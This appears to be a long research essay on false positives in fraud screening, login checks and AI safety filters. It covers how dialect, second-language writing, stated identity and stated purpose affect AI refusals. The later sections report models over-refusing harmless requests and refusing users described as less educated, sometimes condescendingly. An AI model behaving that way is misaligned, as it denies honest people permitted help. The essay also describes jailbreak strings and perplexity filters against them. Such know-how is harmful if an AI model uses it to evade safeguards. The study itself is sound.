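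Several features in jAEhEEkIM's *operationbench-baf-raw*, a public copy of the data, touch on privacy. They record whether the applicant's email provider is free, whether the request came from outside the bank's country, and whether the home phone number is valid. Others record the device's operating system, the session length, whether the applicant chose to stay logged in, and how many email addresses the device had recently used. An honest applicant with a free email address, no home phone and a VPN that exits abroad could stand out on the first three.

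Jesus and colleagues compared errors by age, and *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) later used the data to compare groups by age, income and employment. Anyone could also use the data to compare false positive rates for applicants with foreign and domestic internet connections, which would come closer to a rate for VPN users than any comparison by age.

Jesus and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged 5% of honest applicants, rather than applying the cost rule. They say banks typically impose such a limit because a wrongly rejected customer may go elsewhere. Even with that limit, most rejections are mistakes. If 1% of 100,000 applications are fraudulent and the bank catches 75.4% of them, it stops 754 fraudsters and rejects 4,950 honest people. That is better than accepting everyone only if a missed fraud costs more than about 6.6 times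 as much as a wrong rejection.

The team trained 100 models with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, on the first six months of data and tested them on the last two. Among the models that caught the most fraud, the false positive rate for people aged 50 or under was about 0.3 times the rate for people over 50, so honest older applicants were more than three times as likely to be flagged. People over 50 submitted 23% of applications, so an overall false positive rate of 5% would mean a rate of roughly 11% for them and 3% for younger people.

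This gap doesn't seem to come from the artificial data. *FairGBM* (Cruz, Belém and colleagues, 2022) tested models on more than 500,000 real account applications. The ordinary models that caught the most fraud scored about 33% for fairness between age groups, on a scale where 100% means equal false positive rates. Both results come from Feedzai and rest on similar bank data, so they aren't fully independent.

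Fraud was twice as common in applications made in the name of someone over 50 (1.8%) as in the rest (0.9%). Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks offer older customers larger credit lines. If so, honest older applicants suffer for what their impersonators do, much as an honest Tor user suffers for what strangers did from the same exit node.

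Three of the other datasets vary the group sizes, the fraud rates or how easy fraud is to spot in each group, sometimes more than one at once. In each pair of figures below, the larger or younger group comes first.

| Dataset | Share of applications | Fraud rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | Honest older applicants flagged over three times as often |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | 1.1% and 1.1% | Many models fairer, but results vary more |
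| Variant II | 50% and 50% | 0.4% and 1.9% | About as unequal as Base |
| Variant III | 50% and 50% | 1.1% and 1.1%, with fraud easier to spot in the first group | More fraud caught, but about as unequal as Base |

Unequal fraud rates probably contribute to the gap between groups, since many models were fairer in Variant I, where the rates were equal. However, the group sizes also changed in that variant. The researchers were surprised that the gap did not widen in Variant II, where fraud rates differed much more, and Variant III produced a similar gap with equal fraud rates.

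### Equal precision against equal false positive rates

Predictive equality requires a classifier to flag honest members of each group at the same rate. A bank might prefer equal precision, which means that flagged members of each group are equally likely to be committing fraud. When fraud rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier generally can't achieve both without catching a different share of the fraud in each group.

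To see why, start with a group of N people. If p is the fraud rate and TPR is the true positive rate (the detection rate), the classifier catches N × p × TPR fraudsters. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for precision. For every fraudster it catches, the classifier also flags (1 − PPV) / PPV honest people. Multiplying the two gives the number of honest people flagged, and dividing by the N × (1 − p) honest people in the group gives the false positive rate:

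FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

Suppose a classifier has a precision of 50% and a detection rate of 80% in two groups of 100,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate | 2% | 1% |
| Fraudsters caught | 1,600 | 800 |
| Honest people flagged | 1,600 | 800 |
| All honest people | 98,000 | 99,000 |
| False positive rate | 1.63% | 0.81% |

If group A's false positive rate fell to 0.81% while the classifier still caught 80% of the group's fraudsters, it would flag only about 790 honest people in that group. Precision for group A would rise to 67%, so a flagged person in group B would now be more likely to be innocent than a flagged person in group A. Raising the threshold for group A can't achieve this, because it would also let more of the group's fraudsters through.

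Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who studied predictions of reoffending, gave a mathematical version of this result in 2017. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. With one threshold for everyone, precision was fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates were 26.7% and 9.3%, and no choice of threshold closed the gap.

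In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned real bank applications to two invented groups, A and B, so that fraud was two or four times as common in A. The models then wrongly flagged honest applicants in A more often than those in B, but missed a smaller share of the fraud in A. Hiding the group from the models was enough to balance the errors between the two groups.

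In another experiment, the two groups had equal fraud rates, but the researchers added signals that helped distinguish fraudsters from honest people only in group B. The models then did worse for group A, flagging more of its honest members and missing more of its fraudsters. Withholding group membership from the models widened the gap in false positives.

Privacy-protective users may be closer to this second case. Because a provider knows less about them, errors of both kinds could rise even if abuse is no more common among them. Pombal and colleagues didn't study people who withheld information, but their result shows that a higher false positive rate alone is not evidence that a group contains more abusers.

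A serious objection to enforcing predictive equality is that it can treat people with the same estimated risk differently. If errors do the same harm in every group, the cost rule gives everyone the same threshold. A bank that raises the threshold only for group A will accept some of its applicants while rejecting people from group B with the same estimated risk. The objection is weaker when a wrong flag does more damage to one group. If losing an account harms a reporter with a confidential source more than it harms other people, the cost rule supports a higher threshold for that reporter, although the provider may be unable to identify them.

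### Errors that nobody records

A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether that person would have used the account for fraud, so rejected honest applicants look the same as rejected fraudsters in its records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because only the people a system accepts receive a reliable label. The Bank Account Fraud data is less affected than most, since the original bank had screened out only people who failed legal checks or basic conditions such as age and residence.

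The missing labels can also distort later models. If a bank treats rejected applicants as fraudsters and trains its next classifier on those records, the honest applicants it wrongly rejected are used as examples of fraud. Pombal and colleagues simulated this by relabelling honest members of one group as fraudsters in the training data until the group appeared to have twice its real fraud rate. The trained models then flagged the group's honest members more often, and the gap was larger than when the group really had twice as much fraud.

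Complaints supply only some of the missing information. According to Riskified's *How Consumers Respond To False Declines*, few declined shoppers contact the shop, and fraudsters also complain. A firm could instead approve a small random sample of the orders it would otherwise decline and count how many turn out to be honest. A shop can afford the occasional theft that results, but an AI company can hardly answer a random sample of suspected weapons requests to find out which were harmless. It can reread a flagged conversation, which often helps, but this reveals less when an address or a device triggered the flag.

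Surveys can also be used to count wrongful declines, because customers usually know whether a purchase was their own. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to shops, paid the research company Javelin to survey 3,200 US consumers about declines in 2014. According to Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, 15% of legitimate cardholders had at least one purchase declined for suspected fraud in a year, and the declined purchases totaled $118 billion. Of those cardholders, 32% stopped shopping with the merchant and another 26% shopped there less. A later Javelin report, *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (Marchini, 2018), put the share of consumers affected in 2017 at 6.7%. The two figures may not cover the same population, so they don't establish that the problem halved.

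These figures are shares of people, not purchases. Someone who makes 300 card purchases a year would have a 15% chance of at least one false decline if 0.054% of purchases were falsely declined. More recently, Visa's *Fraud and risk* cited a 2026 industry report in which merchants' false positives were still rising while fraud fell for a second year. Visa also sells fraud tools. None of these figures is reported separately for customers who use privacy tools.

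### Remedies and what they cost

Leaving the sensitive trait out of the model is the simplest remedy, but it often fails. Kamalaruban and colleagues trained card-fraud models on two sets of simulated transactions, with the threshold set to allow five false alarms for every fraud caught. The difference between men's and women's false positive rates looked negligible in absolute terms but was significant relative to the rates. Removing gender from the data didn't help, probably because other features revealed it. This suggests that a provider could delete a "uses a VPN" field and still penalise VPN users through signals such as a login city that keeps changing. Because the cardholders were simulated, the study doesn't show that real banks treat women or men worse.

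A firm can also set a separate threshold for each group. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, earlier research found that equalising error rates reduces accuracy only slightly when group membership adds little information to the model's other data, but much more when it adds a lot. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (2022) applied this approach to online fraud, with a different threshold for each country. But the firm has to know a person's group when it decides, and someone using a VPN may be hiding it.

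Cruz and colleagues avoided this with FairGBM, a training method that increases a penalty while one group's false positive rate exceeds the other's. They compared it with ordinary LightGBM and two existing fairness methods on the real bank applications, again with at most 5% of honest applicants flagged. They chose models by a score that gave detection three times the weight of fairness.

| Method | Fairness between age groups | Fraud caught |
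|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LightGBM | 66.6% | 61.1% |
| FairGBM | 87.5% | 65.9% |
| Reweighing with random search | 84.6% | 37.4% |
| Grid search | 98.4% | 23.7% |

Grid search achieved near-perfect fairness but missed about three quarters of the fraud. FairGBM was fairer than the ordinary models and caught more fraud, so catching fraud does not always require a large gap between groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that, in experiments on four standard datasets, fairness methods moved unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total. Both findings can be true because the fairness score Cruz and colleagues used covers only false positive rates.

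### Asking for more proof

Many services use a step-up check, which asks a suspicious user for more evidence, such as a code sent by email, instead of refusing them outright. Risk-based authentication does this at login if the user's IP address and browser look too different from those used in earlier logins.

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues tested this in *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), using a year of logins by 3.3 million customers of Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company. They simulated attackers who already had the right password, set the threshold to stop a given share of them, and replayed the real logins to see how often honest users would face a check. The table gives the median number of logins per check for users with twelve earlier logins.

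| Attackers stopped | Attacker at a random address worldwide | Attacker using an address in the victim's country | Attacker also imitating the victim's device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | no checks | 12 | 12 |

Stopping the last few attackers requires many more checks. Among attackers with an address in the victim's country, raising the share stopped from 98% to 99.5% doubles the number of checks. The data also included 87 real account takeovers. Catching 78% of them required a check every six logins, while catching 83%, or four more takeovers, required a check more often than every second login. The increase is steep, although the percentages are rough because there were only 87 cases.

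People who log in rarely are the most likely to be checked when they do. With the system set to stop 99% of attackers using an address in the victim's country, people who logged in daily were checked at about one login in four, and those who logged in weekly or less were checked at almost every login. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this to browsers and addresses changing between visits. *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021) studied a much smaller service, where most of the 780 users lived in one city, and found that stopping such attackers usually required no checks on honest users.

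Neither study reports a separate rate for honest VPN users. But a daily user whose VPN assigns a new address each time probably looks much like someone who logs in once a month. Choosing a VPN server in the user's own country may not help much, since Wiefling and colleagues gave the exact address a weight of 0.6, the network 0.3 and the country only 0.1. They also tested adding records of past attacks, which works much like address reputation. They concluded that services should use such records cautiously or not at all.

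The cost rule justifies a much lower threshold for a check that takes an honest user a few seconds than for a refusal. The firm can then check more people and still do less harm in total. That reasoning fails for someone who can't complete the check. Wiefling and colleagues warn that people who face an unexpected check after months away may be unable to pass it, and a user who signed up with a disposable email address could be locked out for good.

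They also propose replacing the internet address with the time a message takes to travel between the server and the user. A service could then store less about where its customers are, and an attacker could no longer fake a location with a VPN alone. An honest person who uses a VPN to hide their location would probably still look suspicious.

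## Unusual writing: second-language English and dialect

A harmless request can also look suspicious because of its wording, for instance when someone writes in a second language or a dialect. Some detectors measure how predictable a text is and flag anything that scores too high or too low. Others learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless. If nearly all those examples are in standard English, the detector may treat a dialect's grammar or vocabulary as a sign of harm.

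### Filters for unpredictable text

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model works through a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50. A small mistake can raise perplexity a lot. In an example from *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the early language model GPT-2 gave "This film is good" a perplexity of 137. Replacing "good" with "bad" raised it to 237, but misspelling "good" as "goodd" raised it to 1,045.

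Perplexity filters became a popular idea in 2023, after researchers published an automated way to jailbreak models by adding a string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested one such filter. Its threshold was the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so that it would react to strange wording rather than to a dangerous topic. The filter caught nearly all the attack strings.

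Jain and colleagues then ran the filter on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a standard test set. On average it flagged 6.3% of them, and a version that checked ten tokens at a time flagged 8.9%. The plain filter's rate ranged from 2.7% to 11.1%, depending on which language model calculated the perplexity. They considered it untenable to refuse so many honest requests, and suggested using a high score to trigger other defences or as one clue in a wider search for malicious users. Such a search could disadvantage people whose unusual spelling repeatedly triggers the filter.

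In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) found that among about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some had ten times the perplexity of the attack strings. These were mostly single words or short phrases, especially ones containing misspellings, non-English words, code, mathematics or odd symbols. The datasets didn't identify second-language or dyslexic writers, so the study gives no separate rate for either group.

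Attack strings are long, and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were mostly short, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. They report that this resolved the false positives. In testing, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. Adding length probably helps least with long messages full of misspellings, which they didn't test separately.

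Later studies make the filter look less worthwhile. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the filter worked very well against an attack that produced gibberish and poorly against one that produced readable text. The paper also lists code, web addresses and mathematics as likely sources of false positives. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested a more fluent attack, which raised average perplexity in only 9 of 21 examples. Perplexity varied so much between ordinary texts that any threshold would have caused many false positives or many missed attacks. None of these papers reports using such a filter on a live service, so the rates of 6% and 9% indicate how often honest users would be wrongly flagged if one were deployed.

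### Detectors of AI-written text

Schools and publishers use a different kind of detector to find AI-written text. Many of these also rely on perplexity, but they treat low rather than high perplexity as evidence of AI writing, because language models tend to write predictable text.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an exam in English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American essays as AI-written. At least one detector flagged 89 of the 91 TOEFL essays, and all seven flagged 18 of them.

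The two sets of essays differed in more than the writers' first language, so Liang and colleagues changed the wording and tested them again. When ChatGPT gave the TOEFL essays a richer vocabulary, their false positive rate fell to 12%, even though an AI had now edited them. When it simplified the American essays, their rate rose to 57%. This is good evidence that limited vocabulary caused many of the errors.

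A larger study, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), found a less consistent pattern across 16 detectors and 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of whom were learning English. Four detectors showed a clear bias against English learners, and none showed an equally clear bias in their favour. Three detectors were more likely to flag essays by better-off students, while two were more likely to flag essays by poorer students.

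The statistical model behind these results adjusted for each essay's length and perplexity. If second-language writers are flagged because their text has low perplexity, as Liang and colleagues argue, that adjustment would hide part of the bias. However, the unadjusted gap in average score between English learners and other students was also below 0.05 for 13 of the 16 detectors. An error rate of 61% is therefore a poor guide to AI-text detectors in general.

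Stowe and colleagues also found that seven detectors flagged non-white English learners significantly more often than other students, while only one did so for white English learners. But the white group was about an eighth the size of the non-white one, so the same bias would have been harder to detect in it.

More accurate detectors tended to show less bias, and the most accurate one had almost no gap between English learners and other writers. Better classifiers may therefore help second-language writers in a way that they probably would not help VPN users.

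The two uses of perplexity also make it hard to predict whether an attack filter would flag second-language writing. Simple, correctly spelled English has low perplexity, which an attack filter doesn't flag but an AI-text detector may. Misspellings raise perplexity. The same uncertainty applies to a whistleblower who disguises their style. Text rewritten in plain, common words would probably pass an attack filter, but invented spelling mistakes could trigger it.

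### Dialect and safety filters

The most direct evidence on dialect comes from filters for image generators. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts from standard American English into five dialects. They then ran every version through two research or open-source text filters, NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and a commercial one, OpenAI's Moderation API. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

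| English dialect | NSFW-T | LatentGuard | OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | 3.8% | 0.21% |
| African American | 32.4% | 8.1% | 0.09% |
| Chicano | 43.8% | 2.8% | 0.21% |
| Colloquial Singaporean | 21.3% | 8.6% | 0.25% |
| Indian | 15.7% | 1.3% | 0.17% |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | 6.5% | 0.17% |

NSFW-T was nearly three times as likely to flag a harmless prompt in Chicano English as the same prompt in standard English, but it flagged Jamaican English about half as often as standard English. OpenAI's filter flagged between two and six of the 2,400 harmless prompts in each version, so it showed no sign of a higher false positive rate for dialect. It caught slightly less of the harmful material in dialect, by under five percentage points in every case.

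OpenAI's rates may be low partly because the harmless prompts were easy to classify. Kim and colleagues based them on captions of everyday photographs, such as a boy on a skateboard. A question in dialect about medicines or household chemicals is closer to the boundary between what a classifier allows and what it flags, so a small effect of style could matter more there.

The unfamiliarity of the text doesn't explain the 28-point increase in NSFW-T's false positive rate for Chicano English. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, according to a model that represents meaning as numbers. The typos changed the filter's false positive rate by less than half a percentage point.

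With LatentGuard, by contrast, typos alone raised the false positive rate by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which accounts for most of its extra flags on harmless African American and Singaporean prompts. That result may matter more to an honest user with dyslexia than anything in the table.

The rewritten prompts are a weakness of the study because no native speakers wrote or checked them. In one prompt, "jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff", and in another, an unmade bed became "all messed up". A filter could react to the words "sick" or "messed up" in any dialect. The researchers translated every prompt back into standard English and found that its meaning and toxicity scores had hardly changed, but translating back could also remove the added slang. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these filters react to surface wording than of what real speakers would encounter.

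Safety measures applied later in the image generator also differed in how often they distorted harmless images. PromptGuard, which adds a hidden safety instruction to the prompt, appeared to distort about 20% of harmless images requested in standard English and between 40% and 50% of those requested in dialect. Another method, which steers the image as the generator draws it, affected 1% or less, whether the request was in standard English or dialect. The measure was crude because it could also count a change of style or layout as distortion, but the gap between the two methods is large.

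Kim and colleagues then retrained a filter of the same type as NSFW-T. When all the training data was in standard English, the filter's false positive rates for dialect differed from its rate for standard English by an average of 11.5 points. With equal amounts of all six varieties, the gap disappeared. Even when 99% of the data was in standard English, the gap was only about 0.1 points. A provider could apparently fix much of the problem with a small number of dialect examples, although the retrained filter's accuracy of nearly 100% suggests that the test was easy.

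### When training on dialect makes things worse

*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026), a much broader study, found that dialect training can have the opposite effect. It tested 16 disinformation detectors across 50 English dialects. These detectors classify news articles and social media posts rather than requests to an AI, but they learn from labelled text in much the same way.

Detectors trained only on standard English missed more disinformation in 33 of the 50 dialects when people had written the original text. Training on dialect instead made them flag more true text as false in 43 dialects. Training on both increased these false positives in all 50, by an average of 11.3 points, though much of that average came from one older model with a rise of 43.5 points.

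Lucas and colleagues also examined 31,189 errors that appeared only after they changed the dialect. False alarms outnumbered misses by 6.5 to 1. The detector's confidence was above 0.95 in 81% of the false alarms, so the provider could correct more than a few of them only by raising the threshold so far that the detector caught much less.

The dialect texts are less realistic than those in the image study. A program applied grammatical rules to existing articles and posts, and one of the paper's examples turns "Our democracy is" into "Our democracys are". When the researchers compared the resulting features with a linguistic atlas of English, the human-written texts scored only about 0.2 on average. The researchers also had no disinformation that speakers had originally written in dialect. The number of affected dialects is therefore less informative than the finding that a change in training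 data can shift a classifier's errors from missed disinformation to false alarms.

The two studies differ on whether adding dialect to the training data is enough. Kim and colleagues had the easier task of separating photo captions from openly harmful prompts, while the other study dealt with true and false news, which can look very similar. AI misuse classifiers face both easy and hard cases, so a provider that retrains its classifier on more dialect should measure false positives and misses for each dialect afterwards.

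### Do models refuse dialect more often?

Dialect could also affect how often the chatbot itself over-refuses. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) used tweets in African American and standard English. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, refused 42% of the prompts in African American English and 39% of those in standard English. After training meant to make the model treat the dialects alike, the rates fell to 5.5% and 2.9%, but the model then refused prompts in African American English almost twice as often as those in standard English. Two other models, including DeepSeek-V3, refused almost nothing in either dialect.

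Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared writing in a dialect with stating an identity. They asked two open models to complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions the user stated an identity, for instance that he was a Black man and a sales executive. In others he said nothing about himself and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) or standard English.

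One of the models, Alibaba's Qwen, never refused. The other, Google's Gemma 3, failed to complete 1,743 of about 13,200 prompts. Only 38 of those were explicit refusals. The rest were what Haq and Saldías call soft refusals, in which the model evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt.

| What the user did | Soft refusals by Gemma | Approximate share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 630 | 28% |
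| Wrote in African American English | 116 | 5% |
| Wrote in standard English, with no stated identity | 95 | 4% |
| Wrote in Singlish | 16 | 1% |

Prompts in dialect led to far fewer soft refusals than prompts that stated an identity, a result Haq and Saldías describe as a "dialect jailbreak". But standard English with no stated identity is a fairer baseline for the effect of style. Compared with that baseline, only Singlish had fewer soft refusals, and African American English had slightly more. Many of the soft refusals may also have been confusion about an unfinished sentence rather than a safety measure.

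The dialect versions also received somewhat more negative answers than the versions with a stated identity. Haq and Saldías see this as weaker protection, and for abusive or inflammatory content it would be. But the difference isn't always harmful. For a prompt about a former US congressman, the dialect versions got the more useful answer, which plainly reported a corruption conviction, while the versions where the user said he was Black or Singaporean got a vague mention of "legal trouble."

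These studies don't show that safety systems generally penalise dialect. NSFW-T heavily over-flagged some dialects, while OpenAI's filter missed slightly more harmful material in dialect but didn't over-flag anyone. Gemma gave evasive answers to Singlish less often than to standard English. One system may therefore wrongly refuse a dialect speaker, and another may protect them less well. If abusers exploited the weaker protection and the provider lowered its threshold in response, honest speakers of that dialect could also face more false positives.

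Most of the filters and models in these studies are small, open or several years old, because outside researchers can run those freely. Large AI companies publish no comparable error rates by dialect for the classifiers that guard their newest models. The OpenAI Moderation result is the closest evidence, but it covers only one filter and harmless prompts that are very easy to classify.

### Stating an identity

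The strongest evidence of unequal refusals concerns what users say about themselves, not how they write. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested three models on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of an invented user before each question.

Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, refused almost 11% of questions when the biography described a non-native English speaker with little education, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The other models showed no such increase. GPT-4 refused 0.03% with that biography and 0.19% without one, while Llama 3 refused 1.8% with it and 2.0% without.

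Claude sometimes gave the user's background as its reason for refusing. In one refusal, it told the invented user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking. When some less educated users from Iran or Russia asked about nuclear power, anatomy, women's health and drugs, Claude refused questions that it answered correctly for other users.

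Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they used were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves that way before asking a science question. Anthropic has since released several successors to Claude 3 Opus. The 11% figure shows that a leading model could behave this way in 2024, but it can't be used as an estimate for current Claude models.

Mentioning an identity can also affect whether a filter flags a sentence. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three open safety filters on sentences from the web. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 38% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 22% of those that mentioned cisgender people. For Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68% and 44%. Two student annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91% of what the filters flagged.

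These rates are much higher than users would encounter, because the researchers compared identities within sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged. Some differences between identities may also come from the web pages the sentences were taken from. Llama Guard flagged 96% of sentences that mentioned Central Americans, but a simple list of sexual words flagged 99% of them, so many may have come from pornographic sites. Even so, a user who mentions being transgender in an ordinary medical question could plausibly face a higher risk of a false positive than one who leaves it out.

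In both experiments with stated identities, the user who revealed nothing was refused less often than the user who gave the most penalised description. Unexpectedly, withholding personal details, as a privacy-protective user might, protected people from a model's bias, although a claim about one's profession or purpose may work differently. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also warn about ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores details about users across conversations. With memory on, a remark about leaving school early could affect answers weeks later, which a user would avoid by keeping it off.

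## Withholding context: does explaining a request reduce refusals?

Describing yourself to a model can backfire, as the invented biographies did with Claude 3 Opus. Explaining the request should be safer. For example, a nurse who asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous gives the model a reason to answer if she adds that she treats overdoses. But if honest people can explain themselves that easily, those who don't may start to look suspicious.

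### The inference from silence

Economists illustrate this with a crate of oranges, an example that Peppet (2011) retells in *Unraveling Privacy*. A buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100 oranges but can't open it before paying. The seller is allowed to stay silent about the number but faces stiff penalties for lying, and the buyer can count the oranges on delivery. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because silence would bring a lower price. Buyers then assume that a silent seller has at most 99, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to the seller with one.

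Peppet, a law professor, expected cheap digital records to do the same to personal information. Some car insurers already offered discounts to drivers who let a device monitor them. Once enough careful drivers accept, an insurer can treat a refusal as a sign of bad driving. An executive at an iris-scanning company made a similar prediction about people who avoided its scanners: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

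The argument depends on conditions that a chatbot conversation mostly lacks. The buyer can count the oranges and punish a lie, whereas a model can't check whether a user is a nurse, and a user who lies about it faces almost no penalty. Peppet accepts that disclosure generally doesn't spread when nobody can verify it. It also stops spreading if some sellers don't know how many oranges they have, because buyers can't tell ignorance from concealment. Similarly, a parent who asks which cleaning products are dangerous together may not know that the question needs explaining.

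Some people also withhold information on principle. When colleges made SAT scores optional, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores, perhaps because they thought the test was biased. Peppet still doubted that such norms would protect information with real economic value.

People also distrust silence for reasons that have little to do with this calculation. Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton of Harvard Business School studied this distrust in a series of experiments. The Los Angeles Times, in *On job applications and dating websites, it's better to reveal* (2016), describes one in which 126 people chose between two possible dates. One had admitted to frequently hiding a sexually transmitted disease from partners, and the other had ticked "Choose not to answer". The person who declined to answer could not be the worse choice on that question,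 but 64% preferred the one who had admitted hiding a disease.

In a hiring experiment, 89% of participants chose a candidate who admitted to an F over one who wouldn't reveal their lowest grade, even though they guessed that the second candidate's grade was higher. They distrusted the second candidate for withholding the grade. Participants were less put off when they were told that a computer glitch had hidden the answers.

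In the Harvard Gazette's *Research gives edge to fessing up* (2016), John explained that the effect appears when people expect disclosure, for instance after a direct question, and that an interviewer rarely notices what a candidate doesn't volunteer. Someone who asks a chatbot a question without giving a reason hasn't refused to answer anything, so the experiments apply better to a service that asks for a purpose and gets no reply. The experiments also measured the reactions of people, not of language models.

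### When an explanation changes the decision

Suppose that an ambiguous request has a 1% chance of being harmful if it arrives without an explanation. The odds of harm are 1 to 99. A user then adds context that honest people are ten times as likely as abusers to be able to supply. The odds fall tenfold:

(1/99) × (1/10) = 1/990

This is a probability of about 0.1%. A provider that refuses requests above a 5% risk will answer both this user and one who explains nothing. If the possible harm is grave enough to lower the threshold to 0.5%, the provider will answer only the user who explained.

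If abusers can make the same claim just as easily, the factor is 1 instead of 1/10 and the probability stays at 1%. A provider with a 0.5% threshold should then refuse both the user who explains and the user who doesn't. Withholding context therefore hurts a user only when the threshold is below 1% and the context is hard to fake.

The share of harmful requests among users who don't explain their requests can change as other users start explaining theirs. Suppose 10,000 ambiguous requests include 100 harmful ones, and the provider starts accepting some proof of purpose, such as a verified profession. Most honest users supply it, and a few abusers fake it.

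| | Harmful requests | Honest requests | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before the change | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Users who supply proof | 9 | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| Users who don't | 91 | 900 | 9.2% |

The 900 honest users without proof are behaving as before, but the chance of harm in their group has risen from 1% to 9.2%. A provider that refuses requests with more than a 5% chance of harm used to answer this group but now refuses it. This is a milder version of what happens to the orange sellers. A reliable way to prove one's purpose could help most honest people and still harm reporters, lawyers and others who have a duty not to use it.

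### Lawyers who state their role

Anyone can type "I am a lawyer", so the claim should make little difference to a model that discounts claims it can't verify. But *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found that it increased refusals in several small open models. A lawyer could run these models on an office computer to keep case files away from AI companies. A lawyer who does so to protect a client's privacy may therefore get more refusals by stating their role, as guides to writing prompts advise.

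Kucherenko and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection of harmless requests that look harmful. The prompts fell into five categories: violent, sexual, harmful, unethical and illegal. Each of four models received every prompt on its own and with three different introductions. These were a claim to be a defence lawyer, a claim to be legal counsel at a national supreme court, and a jailbreak phrase to the effect that the usual restrictions didn't apply. The researchers used another language model and a list of typical phrases to identify refusals, all of which were over-refusals because the prompts were harmless.

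The table gives the share of English prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No introduction | Defence lawyer | Supreme court counsel | Jailbreak phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% | 27.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% | 3.1% |

Gemma and Apertus refused more often after a polite claim to be a lawyer than after an instruction to ignore their restrictions. Qwen 3 rarely refused in any version, although its small increase in refusals with the lawyer introduction was barely statistically significant.

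Kucherenko and colleagues summarise the effect as a 2- to 20-fold increase. The combined English rates rose less, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 in the three models other than Qwen. The largest proportional increase in combined rates was in French, where the supreme court introduction raised Apertus's refusals from 1.4% to 25.1%. In German, Apertus's refusals rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%, while Llama's rose from 16.5% to 53.3%. Lawyers in Geneva and Zurich could therefore get very different results from the same software.

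The researchers also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of real criminal judgments by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. With the supreme court introduction, Llama's refusals in English rose from 18.8% to 69%. Gemma and Qwen refused almost nothing with or without the introduction. This test is a better guide to everyday legal work than OR-Bench, and the results suggest that the choice of model matters more than whether lawyers mention their job.

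The study doesn't establish why refusals rose. Kucherenko and colleagues reworded the introductions and still found more refusals where they tested the new versions, but every version claimed a legal role. An introduction from someone in an unrelated job, such as a gardener, would have helped show whether the models were reacting to legal authority or to any introduction.

### Cyber defenders who state their authorisation

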